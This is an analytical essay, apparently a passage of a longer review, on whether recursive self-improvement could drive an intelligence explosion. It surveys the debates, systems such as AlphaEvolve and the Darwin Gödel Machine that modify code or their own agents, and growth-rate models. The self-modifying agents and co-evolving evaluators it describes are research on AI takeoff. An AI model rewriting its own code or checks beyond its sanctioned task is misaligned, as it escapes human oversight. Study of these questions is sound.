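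Chollet thought brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might be 50 times faster if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, and at most five times faster if only the computers sped up 1,000 times. So even he allowed for a large loss to bottlenecks.

### What "general" could mean

The same argument broke out again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun thought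 they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, but answered that a system that can do something in principle may still do it badly with limited resources. That qualification matters because without it even exhaustive search would count as a general algorithm.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related objection in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He concluded that there would be no "wonder algorithm", only "better and better gadgets".

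Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but described an AI he thought anyone would call superintelligent. It would say whatever Albert Einstein would have said, while thinking a thousand times faster. Given everything Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of other geniuses, with thousands of copies working together. At worst, an AI could imitate Einstein by simulating his brain neuron by neuron, so such a system is possible in principle if the mind is a kind of computation.

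Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to many other areas, including world affairs. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed would hardly help. He is right about blind search. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of theories to check, a searcher who is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. But Aaronson's AI wouldn't search blindly, because he assumed it was as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts before he made it faster.

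Pinker's better argument was that making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. Clinical trials and particle accelerator experiments take time, and scientists need the results to decide where to look next. Aaronson had allowed for some of this by having his AI propose experiments and wait for the results, though the wait would feel excruciatingly slow to it.

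In a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Pinker compared superintelligence to the superpowers of a comic-book hero. He argued that machines can fly and see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and nobody will find one physiology that provides every superpower. Aaronson answered that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have made the same argument against a single device that plays music, does difficult calculations and orders food. This is a good answer to the claim that one mechanism can't support many unlike abilities. But people had to write a separate program for nearly every one of these uses, which is close to what Pinker means by gadgets.

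Language models are harder for Pinker to explain. In 2022 he wrote that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. People now use its successors for all of these tasks, and the same model can do them all. That generality still has gaps. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* (2026), training models to reason step by step made them much better at maths, logic and coding, but they didn't suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. It adds that many people thought this was changing with newer systems at the start of 2026.

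### General enough for AI research

Recursive self-improvement requires only a system that can do AI research, which means proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and making sense of the results. Someone could accept that no algorithm is good at all possible problems and still expect one to be good at these tasks.

Most of what Chollet, LeCun and Pinker say about generality leaves open the possibility that a machine could be specialised in AI research, just as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus. By Pinker's definition, improving AI is a goal in an environment like any other, and a gadget for it would be enough. Yudkowsky similarly argued in his reply to Chollet that evolution didn't specialise humans for building AI, so a machine designed for programming might have an advantage over us.

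The bottlenecks Chollet describes and the experiments Pinker says are needed would slow down even a system that was brilliant at AI research. They would slow it less than they slow medicine or particle physics, since most AI experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for a patient to recover. But large training runs still take months and many chips. This is a reason to expect a slower process, whether one algorithm does the research or a hundred do.

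Hanson addressed the narrower claim in a note he added to *AI risk, again*. Some people thought that models trained to predict the next word would match or exceed human performance, given enough data and hardware. Hanson replied that this wouldn't be enough for rapid self-improvement. Even to attempt it, a system would have to be very good at designing and testing alternative architectures, and that still wouldn't guarantee success. If AI research depends on thousands of small insights, as he believes, no single discovery will suddenly make a system good at it. But developers could build up that ability gradually, and the resulting system could then look for small insights itself. Hanson's argument is therefore a reason to expect automated AI research to arrive in stages and at several companies, but not much reason to think it will never arrive.

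Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that the full automation of AI research is plausible but questions what it would produce. He writes that the industry once pursued general intelligence but has turned to coding and AI research in the hope that the rest will follow. Reed doubts it will, because he thinks that a system can't get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. A company can generate coding exercises inside a data centre, but not real lawsuits or patients. The uneven progress of reasoning models fits this view, although newer systems may weaken the evidence.

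If Reed is right, recursive self-improvement could produce systems that are very good at AI research and much less capable elsewhere. Whether it could still accelerate depends on what counts as a better AI. The company can test each generation inside its data centre if the AI only has to be better at AI research. But if it also has to be better at medicine and law, every round of improvement would depend on evidence from outside, which won't arrive faster just because the researchers work faster.

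## The case that self-improvement needs no single algorithm

A system of many separate parts could improve itself if some parts were good at improving the others. Yudkowsky and the engineer Eric Drexler both describe recursive self-improvement this way, although they disagree about whether the parts have to form one mind. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that do this to a limited extent.

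### Yudkowsky on minds with many parts

Six years before his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002; published as a book chapter in 2007). He compared the parts of a mind to organs. A heart doesn't catch prey, but it supplies oxygen to the parts of the body that do, so an animal without one can't hunt at all. He thought many parts of a mind similarly do internal jobs that the other parts depend on.

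He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way a single equation can explain many physical phenomena. Researchers could train neural networks on many kinds of problems, but he considered such algorithms tools, not complete minds. Language models challenge this view, because a single network now does many jobs that he expected to require separately designed parts.

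Yudkowsky still expected AI to improve itself, and he described how improving one part would help improve the others. The parts of a mind give it general talents, which combine with experience to make it good at particular jobs, including programming. The AI can then use its programming skill to rewrite the parts. If it rewrites its memory to find relevant past cases faster, it also gets better at debugging, so it may be able to fix a planning component that was too complicated for it before. Better planning might then let it improve its memory again.

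The more of its own parts an AI can rework, the further each gain spreads. If it can rework only a few, each gain leads to a smaller one and progress levels off, as in Chalmers's example. If it could rework nearly everything, and each gain led to another at least as large, the gains would not die out. Yudkowsky expected the AI to do only a small share of the work at first, improving minor components against clear performance measures that its programmers supplied. He warned that "we cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core".

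So his account needs general intelligence but no single algorithm behind it. He doubted that anyone could get the same breadth by writing a separate program for each kind of problem. He even suspected that specialised programs would fall short of humans in most individual fields.

### Drexler's services

Drexler is much more optimistic about specialised systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he starts from how people make AI. Developers read research, design networks, prepare data, write code, run training and test the results. An AI system that performs one of these tasks for someone is providing a service. If AI services take over the tasks one by one, AI will be improving AI without any system having to modify itself.

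In one round of self-improvement, a company might want a better code-writing service. A research service reads recent papers and records of the current version's mistakes, then suggests changes to the network's design. The current code-writing service turns the suggestions into training programs. Another service selects and cleans the data, another schedules the training runs, and another tests the trained candidates on problems they haven't seen. The company then starts using the best candidate. In the next round, the new code-writing service makes fewer errors in the training programs and writes better software for the data and scheduling services.

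The old code writer contributed one piece of work, and then its successor replaced it. It didn't need a goal of becoming more intelligent or any understanding of the whole process. Drexler contrasts this improvement, spread across many systems, with the usual picture of a single agent rewriting itself. People could continue to choose the goals and approve each new version.

Any task that still waits for a person delays every round, and how much this matters depends on whether faster work elsewhere can make up for it. The services also have to work well together. A new code-writing service might score better on its tests and still produce programs that the scheduling service can't run, so a person or another service has to test the combination.

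### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works much like one of Drexler's services. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as an agent that improves programs when a computer can score the results. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is the code that does the scoring. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

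1. It picks a program from its database to work on, along with some earlier ones for inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. A Gemini language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

AlphaEvolve uses two Gemini models. Flash, the faster one, explores a wide range of ideas, while the more powerful Pro contributes deeper suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025). AlphaEvolve usually runs easy tests first to avoid wasting computing power on bad candidates. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, highly ranked programs go back into the database, and the selection method also preserves variety. Otherwise the search might settle too early on one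 approach.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

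The results more relevant to recursive self-improvement came from Google's own computing systems. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in data centres and a way to simplify circuits in Google's AI chips. It also cut the training time of Gemini, the model it relies on, by about 1%. This is a weak form of recursive self-improvement, because the saving was small and people still had to train the next Gemini.

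During an AlphaEvolve search, the Gemini models, the evaluator and the basic search procedure stayed the same, but the language model could suggest better instructions for the prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve is no use for problems that need experiments by hand, because it can't score its ideas.

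### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests.

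The experiment began with one coding agent, a pretrained language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The resulting agent then attempted a set of programming tasks. It joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a weak agent sometimes leads to a strong one.

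The best agents' scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system had given itself better editing tools, better ways of handling long inputs, and a procedure for reviewing its own solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents' improvements made them better at improving themselves. In one version, the original agent wrote every modification, so earlier improvements could not help produce later ones. This version did worse than the full system, as did a version with no archive, in which each new agent could build only on the latest one. The first comparison is the best evidence that the agents' improvements helped them make further improvements.

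The model had probably seen some SWE-bench problems in training, but the first and last agents used the same model, so its prior knowledge can't explain the rise without the new code. The new features also helped with other models and other benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the agents had only learned the quirks of one test.

The pretrained model, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive all stayed fixed. Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good parent. Live-SWE-Agent creates new tools for itself while working on a problem, without waiting for a separate round of self-modification.

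*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system, as making its modification procedure editable, with gains in more than one field. In principle, such a system can improve how it searches for improvements as well as how it writes code. This is closer to recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's strict sense, though to meet that definition the system would also have to avoid diminishing returns.

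### The general model inside the loop

Someone who believes in the single algorithm can reasonably reply that AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine get their ideas from large language models that companies had already trained for general use. AlphaEvolve used the same Gemini models to propose changes to a matrix method, a chip circuit and a scheduling program, without redesigning them for each job. On this view, the collection depends on one general algorithm, and the other parts are tools built around it.

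The history of AlphaEvolve partly supports this, since it is more capable than its predecessor, FunSearch, and depends more heavily on the general model. FunSearch could develop only a single function of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of suggestions from a small language model, and larger models gave no benefit. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions and can rework whole files, and Novikov and colleagues found that it does better as the underlying model improves.

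But the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled both of its scores without any change to its models. Much of the final agents' ability came from the tools and procedures around those models. The models were existing products with extensive knowledge from human writing, which makes them very different from the simple, undiscovered core that Byrnes has in mind.

These systems therefore show that a self-improvement loop can run without one algorithm doing all the work, and without anyone first discovering a new one, but not that it can run without a general component. Showing that would require building Drexler's loop entirely from narrow specialists, which may never be worth the trouble. If one model can read papers, suggest designs and write code, a company has little reason to develop a separate system for each. Drexler's argument still works if the services share a model, but his loop would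 then be weaker evidence against the need for generality.

Leaving the model unchanged also limits how much these systems are likely to improve. Better tools can help a model use its abilities more effectively, but the gains will probably shrink, as they did for Yampolskiy's program that sped up its own code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their training scripts and train a new model, but they left this for later because it would be expensive and much more complicated. AI companies already use language models to help build the next ones, which does change the model, but people still direct the process.

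### Does a system have to represent itself?

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjectured in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system, whatever kind of algorithm it uses, can sustain recursive self-modification only if it can represent and simulate itself.

The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. His solution was a machine that carries a coded description of its own design. It follows the description to build another machine, then copies the description and attaches the copy to the new machine. Von Neumann thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler ones, while machines above it could build others more complex than themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that AI has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can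 model its own workings well enough to change them.

Their mathematics rests on Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any computable rule f that turns every program into some program. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e which behaves exactly like the program f(e):

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes. Let f be a rule that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a modified version of the program. The theorem then guarantees that some program does this to its own code, so such self-improvement is logically possible.

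To argue that self-representation is also necessary, they consider a program that can make any edit to any part of itself. One possible edit is to change nothing, which they argue requires the program to write out its entire code. It can't store a literal copy of itself, because a part of a program is always shorter than the whole. So it must contain a compact description of itself and some machinery for expanding it, much like von Neumann's machine.

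The proof assumes that the program isn't given its own code from outside, that it works out the edits itself, and that it changes itself by writing out a complete new version. A program that edits its code in place doesn't need to reproduce the parts it leaves alone.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the requirement by keeping its code in ordinary files, which the agent opens. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would say that a system which gets its code from outside isn't fully autonomous. That is true in their sense, but dependence on a file system is trivial and would hardly slow an intelligence explosion. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improved without being able to edit its language model, so it didn't need to be able to change every part of itself.

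Each of Drexler's AI services can work on the others, so none of them needs a description of itself. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, similarly suggests viewing a self-improving system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Human researchers have been improving AI for decades without a description of their own brains.

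Self-representation does not guarantee improvement either, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge. They prove that a program of their kind can eventually turn itself into any other program, but the proof uses a scoring rule that accepts every change, good or bad. They also show that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets a given standard of performance, so a real system has to rely on limited tests.

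Testing seems to be the bigger problem in the experiments that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite. Language models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback soon stopped improving, and sometimes got worse. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor understanding of themselves, but the cause could equally be that the models had no reliable way to tell a good correction from a bad one. The Darwin Gödel Machine did have one, and it made large gains with only the self-knowledge that its code and test records provided. The tests can also change over time. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 system, develops its evaluators along with its agents, but this helps only if the new evaluators still reward real improvement.

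Yampolskiy sees self-reference as an obstacle because a system would need all its memory to model itself completely, leaving no room to record the results. He also worries that as a system becomes more complex, understanding itself may take exponentially more intelligence, so that it loses the ability to do so. These problems are serious for a machine that has to understand its whole design before changing it, but much less so for one that can work on one component at a time and test the result.

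Partial self-knowledge is still useful. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine looked at their own failures before deciding what to change. An agent that could also predict the effect of a change would waste fewer tests. This could make improvement much faster for large training runs, where each test may take weeks and thousands of chips.

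## Arguments from growth rates, for and against

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself for 80 rounds, but its tests had a maximum score, so the results don't show whether progress would speed up or fade out. Other writers have tried to settle that question from growth rates, by looking at how much capability people gain when they add researchers or computing power. These writers say little about how the AI would work inside.

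### Solomonoff's two equations

The halving example that Ord borrows from Solomonoff simplifies a model with two equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines that do computer science as well as people and get cheaper as computers do. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for yearly spending on the machines. Both c and x start at 1. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Then:

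dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The upper equation says that the community grows as fast as money can buy new machines. The lower one says that twice as many researchers make computing get cheaper twice as fast. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halved the cost every four years, which makes A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

At first, growth comes mostly from spending. Once the community is large, the c² term dominates, so a community twice the size grows about four times as fast. As a result, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.6 years if R = 1, 11.1 years if R = 0.1, and 21.5 years if R = 0.01. Spending a hundred times as much shortens the time by a factor of less than five, because the date depends mostly on the falling price of computing.

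He thought R = 0.1 was realistic. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 of them would cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving would reduce that to about 100 million, and he assumed spending of ten million a year. He warned that an infinity usually means the equations no longer hold, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years.

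The equations apply only after someone has found an algorithm, although it doesn't appear in them. Solomonoff expected that researchers would first need a general theory of problem solving, covering how to learn, form new concepts and store knowledge usefully. He called this the most critical bottleneck and thought it could take one to fifty years. He accepted that running many expert systems (programs full of facts about particular fields) on one very large computer might produce something superficially similar, but he expected serious limitations because much of human thinking is unconscious and may work differently.

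He also relied on parallel hardware, since he counted 10,000 copied machines as equal to the whole community. In an afterthought he suggested that this estimate was too cautious, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas in full detail, whereas scientists have to talk. He therefore expected n times the processing capacity to produce much more than n times the science, but gave no measurements to support this.

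### Chalmers on proportionate gains

Chalmers calls Solomonoff's version a speed explosion, because the machines think faster without necessarily thinking better. His own argument is about how well they think, and it depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better designers. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the chain. Chalmers needs this growth to hold for only one kind of system, and only for enough generations to get far beyond humans. In principle, the chain could start with a system well below human level.

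Chalmers does require the method that produces the first system to be extendible, meaning that improving the method leads to more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain in software may not qualify, because a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent than the original brain. A learning algorithm probably does, because people can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. This condition is much weaker than requiring a single algorithm that does everything.

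Chalmers's evidence for proportionate gains is thin. He says that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, and that it isn't obvious Turing's machines could design anything. These are good objections to the example, though the thesis could still be true. Few people have examined it closely. When Chalmers replied to 26 contributions on his article in 2012,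 he said he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on this thesis.

Arguments from growth rates also depend on the choice of units. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some measure of intelligence, so that each is twice as intelligent as its maker. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines score about 6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6, and improve by only 15%, 13% and 12%. Chalmers accepts that rescaling can break his argument this way, and he asks for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence. But people have few intuitions about what it would mean to be twice as intelligent as Turing. It is safer to measure something concrete, such as how long each doubling of computing power takes.

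### The curve of capability

Sceptics also argue from growth rates, claiming that each doubling of resources yields about the same gain. In the late 1980s, an extra half a megabyte doubled a home computer's memory and made a noticeable difference. Twenty years later, a similar improvement still required doubling the memory, but that took two gigabytes, about four thousand times as much. On this view, the same "curve of capability" applies to most things people try to improve, so an AI that works on itself should make steady progress at best.

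The clearest case is chess, where Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. This makes sense given how chess programs work. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 lines of play, and looking six ahead means a million. Ten times the computing power therefore lets the program look one move further.

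Chip design is a more important example, because it already contains a feedback loop. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, but each generation is also harder to design than the last. For decades the result was steady exponential growth, with no explosion. Science as a whole seems similar, since its progress over the last few centuries has depended on exponentially more researchers and more powerful instruments.

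The curve has two explanations. One is that many problems are hard to solve even when a solution is easy to check. Computer scientists widely believe that some of these problems have no fast general method (the conjecture P ≠ NP). The effort can then grow exponentially with the size of the problem, as it does in Pinker's search through possible theories. The other explanation is Amdahl's law, applied to improvement in general. If a task takes up 10% of the time spent on a job, a perfect solution to that task saves only that 10%.

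Neither explanation rules out large gains. P ≠ NP is about the hardest cases, but a clever algorithm can exploit the structure of a particular case. In 1977 cryptographers challenged the public to factor a 129-digit number, which they expected to take quadrillions of years. A team factored it in 1994 using a much better algorithm and computers lent by volunteers. A defender of the curve can answer that factoring is a small part of some bigger problem, where Amdahl's law limits progress, but one can say that about any breakthrough by choosing a big enough problem. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant problem is AI research, so the gain depends on how much of that research the new method speeds up.

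"The same gain" is also ambiguous. It could mean the same number of points, as with Elo ratings, or the same percentage, as when doubling the effort put into chip design doubles what the chips can do. The second reading gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which doesn't rule out an explosion. Suppose capability C grows at a rate proportional to Cᵏ. Growth is slower than exponential if k is below 1 and exponential if k is 1. If k is above 1, C becomes infinite in a finite time. On the same scales, a plot of growth rate against capability is a straight line with slope k in every case. Sceptics therefore need evidence that the slope is no more than 1 when AI does the research.

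### What happened in Go

Go is another of the sceptics' examples, but it fits their argument less well. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest Go programs relied on knowledge that programmers had written in by hand. They played no better on faster processors, and some could make no use of the extra computing power. The search methods that had worked well in chess didn't help much because Go offers so many moves. Thompson and colleagues note that chess has 400 possible positions after each player has moved once, while Go has more than 130,000.

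In the second half of the 2000s, Go programs switched to Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays many games from the resulting position to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and counts how often it wins. It then spends more trial games on the moves that have done best so far. With twice the computing power, it can play about twice as many games, which makes its estimates more accurate. Many processors can also play trial games at the same time. After the switch, Go programs began to gain a fairly constant amount of playing strength from each doubling of computing power, as chess programs did. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 Elo points for ten times the computing power.

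The curve appeared only after someone had found an algorithm that could use the hardware. Before that, doubling the hardware barely improved play. Someone who measured the returns in 2000 might have concluded that faster computers would never help at Go, and would have concluded the opposite from the same measurement a few years later. The curve describes the returns from a scalable algorithm people already have, so we can't use it to infer whether an undiscovered one exists or how steep its curve would be.

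Go is also weak evidence for a sudden takeoff. Monte Carlo tree search was fairly simple and used parallel hardware well, but programs took about another decade to beat the best human players. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut had guessed that this might take a hundred years or longer. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016 by combining the search with neural networks. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that it used 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer. Getting better at Go also didn't make a program better at designing Go programs, so its skill didn't feed back into research.

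### Human evolution and a test of the curve

The step from chimpanzee to human, Yudkowsky's precedent for a sudden jump, looks like an exception to the curve because a threefold increase in brain size came with an enormous change in ability. Defenders of the curve reply that chimpanzees were already very good at perception, movement and social reasoning but almost entirely lacked the symbolic thought needed for language and arithmetic, so evolution added the one missing piece of a nearly complete system. They don't expect a similar jump in AI, because researchers have worked on every promising approach and no important ability has been left far behind. Engineers also copy each other's inventions, whereas other species couldn't copy ours.

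Yudkowsky objected that nothing supports the claim that this was the only such jump. He said that chimpanzees were complete animals suited to their environment, with no piece missing, and that the ability to rewrite one's own code might bring another jump of the same kind. He also thought the argument ignored feedback and a hardware overhang. Other critics argued that agriculture, industrialisation and computers had each later changed how fast growth could happen.

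The sceptics' explanation is compatible with the existence of the algorithm they doubt. If AI systems had excellent memory, arithmetic and search but lacked a general way to learn, their abilities would be as uneven as the chimpanzee's. Byrnes believes something close to this about language models. The claim that researchers have tried every promising approach doesn't refute him, because researchers can work on the right problem for decades without finding the solution, as Go programmers did.

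The argument can be tested. If the curve is wrong, feeding the output of an improvement process back into it should produce sustained, faster-than-exponential progress wherever people do it. Sceptics point to programming tools, chip design and EURISKO, none of which produced such progress. But people did much of the essential thinking in these loops. Better chips made design software run faster without making the engineers think faster, so the engineers could easily have become the limit. These cases are good evidence against an explosion while people remain in the loop, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over their part.

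The test is also too demanding. An explosion needs only one loop to accelerate for long enough, so dozens that grow steadily wouldn't rule it out.

### Starting from the pace of human research

The essay *Why AI may not foom* tries to estimate the speed of self-improvement directly. It sorts possible improvements to an AI's software into tiers, starting with those that give the most benefit for the least work. Completing each tier doubles the quality of the software. The growth rate then depends on how much more work each tier takes than the one before, which nobody knows in advance. If each tier takes twice as much work, an AI that is twice as good finishes it in the same time, and growth is exponential. If the work more than doubles, growth is slower than exponential, and if it less than doubles, growth is faster.

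The essay then assumes the middle case. Suppose that in 2080, after 80 years of research, an AI becomes as good as all the world's AI researchers combined. It should then make progress at the same rate they did, adding one year's worth of research each year to the existing 80 years' worth. That is growth of 1.25% a year, and at that rate the software's quality would take more than fifty years to double.

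This holds only if the hardware stays the same. The essay also assumes that an AI with twice the hardware finds improvements twice as fast, because it can divide up the search perfectly. On that assumption, a thousand times the hardware would cut the doubling time from about 55 years to 20 days. The case for a slow takeoff therefore depends on preventing the AI from getting more chips, and the essay recommends careful planning to do so. Assuming a realistic speedup from extra hardware, instead of a perfect one, would affect the answer more than almost any other change to the calculation.

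### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad's broader objection is that proponents of an intelligence explosion need rapid growth to last through many orders of magnitude and haven't shown that it would. Fast growth often stops, and world population is one example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

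One reason to expect the same for AI is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem, not from who is working on it.

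The chip figures contradict Solomonoff's equation for the cost of computing. He assumed that eighteen times as many researchers would make progress eighteen times as fast, but an eighteenfold increase only kept the pace constant. His conclusion could still be right. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed doubled a little over four times. So the research got twice as hard about once every five chip doublings. If AI did that research, each chip doubling might allow the same budget to run twice as many AI researchers. Their number would then grow much faster than the difficulty, and chip progress would still accelerate. Thorstad himself notes that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns.

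Bottlenecks are a stronger objection, because more AI researchers may not remove them. Making better chips requires mining materials, building factories and supplying energy, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also notes that today's transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits are strong evidence against a hardware-driven explosion within weeks, but they are less of an obstacle to improving software on existing chips.

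On software, Thorstad criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) models the rate of progress in AI as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets singular growth by assuming that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He bases this assumption partly on hardware trends, as if chips had kept improving with constant effort, when the effort rose eighteenfold. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence. Thorstad replies that this is possible, but that without evidence the suggestion merely restates the hope behind the whole idea.

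Thorstad's last argument, that performance lags far behind computing power, rests on the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied. For each, they estimated the gain from ten times the computing power:

| Task | What improved | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Weather prediction | Three-day forecasts | One-third of a degree |
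| Protein folding | Match to the real molecule, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of drilling that succeeds | 43 percentage points |

Depending on the field, computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. Thorstad says that if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor. He expects many readers to find that implausible.

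The best reply builds on Ord's point that Elo ratings are logarithms. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, so their odds against a fixed opponent grew by about 24% a year. Thorstad invites his critics to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and these odds are one. The other three scales have limits, so even a perfect system couldn't improve exponentially on them for long. A protein score can't exceed 100, forecast error can't fall below zero, and BP's drilling success rate can't exceed 100%.

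Thorstad is still right that the gains are less than proportional. The odds of winning in chess grew by 24% a year while programs used about 38% more computing power each year. But these figures measure the returns from extra hardware, and better algorithms can change those returns. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program, running on an ordinary PC chip from 1994, would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in a game in 1996, needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

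## Is a general algorithm possible? Evidence from theory, brains and trained networks

Better algorithms have made chess programs far stronger, but a general algorithm would have to do well at different kinds of tasks with a practical amount of computation. Theorists have defined a learner that is about as general as possible, but nobody can build it. Brains and trained neural networks are less general, but they exist, so much of the argument is about how simple their underlying algorithms are.

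### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff worked on general learning long before he wrote about growth rates. In 1964 he proposed a way to predict any sequence that a computer program could produce. Take a string of ones and zeros, x, and consider every program whose output begins with that string. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. The total weight of the programs that fit is

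M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print 0 next.

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out despite being simpler, because it no longer fits the data.

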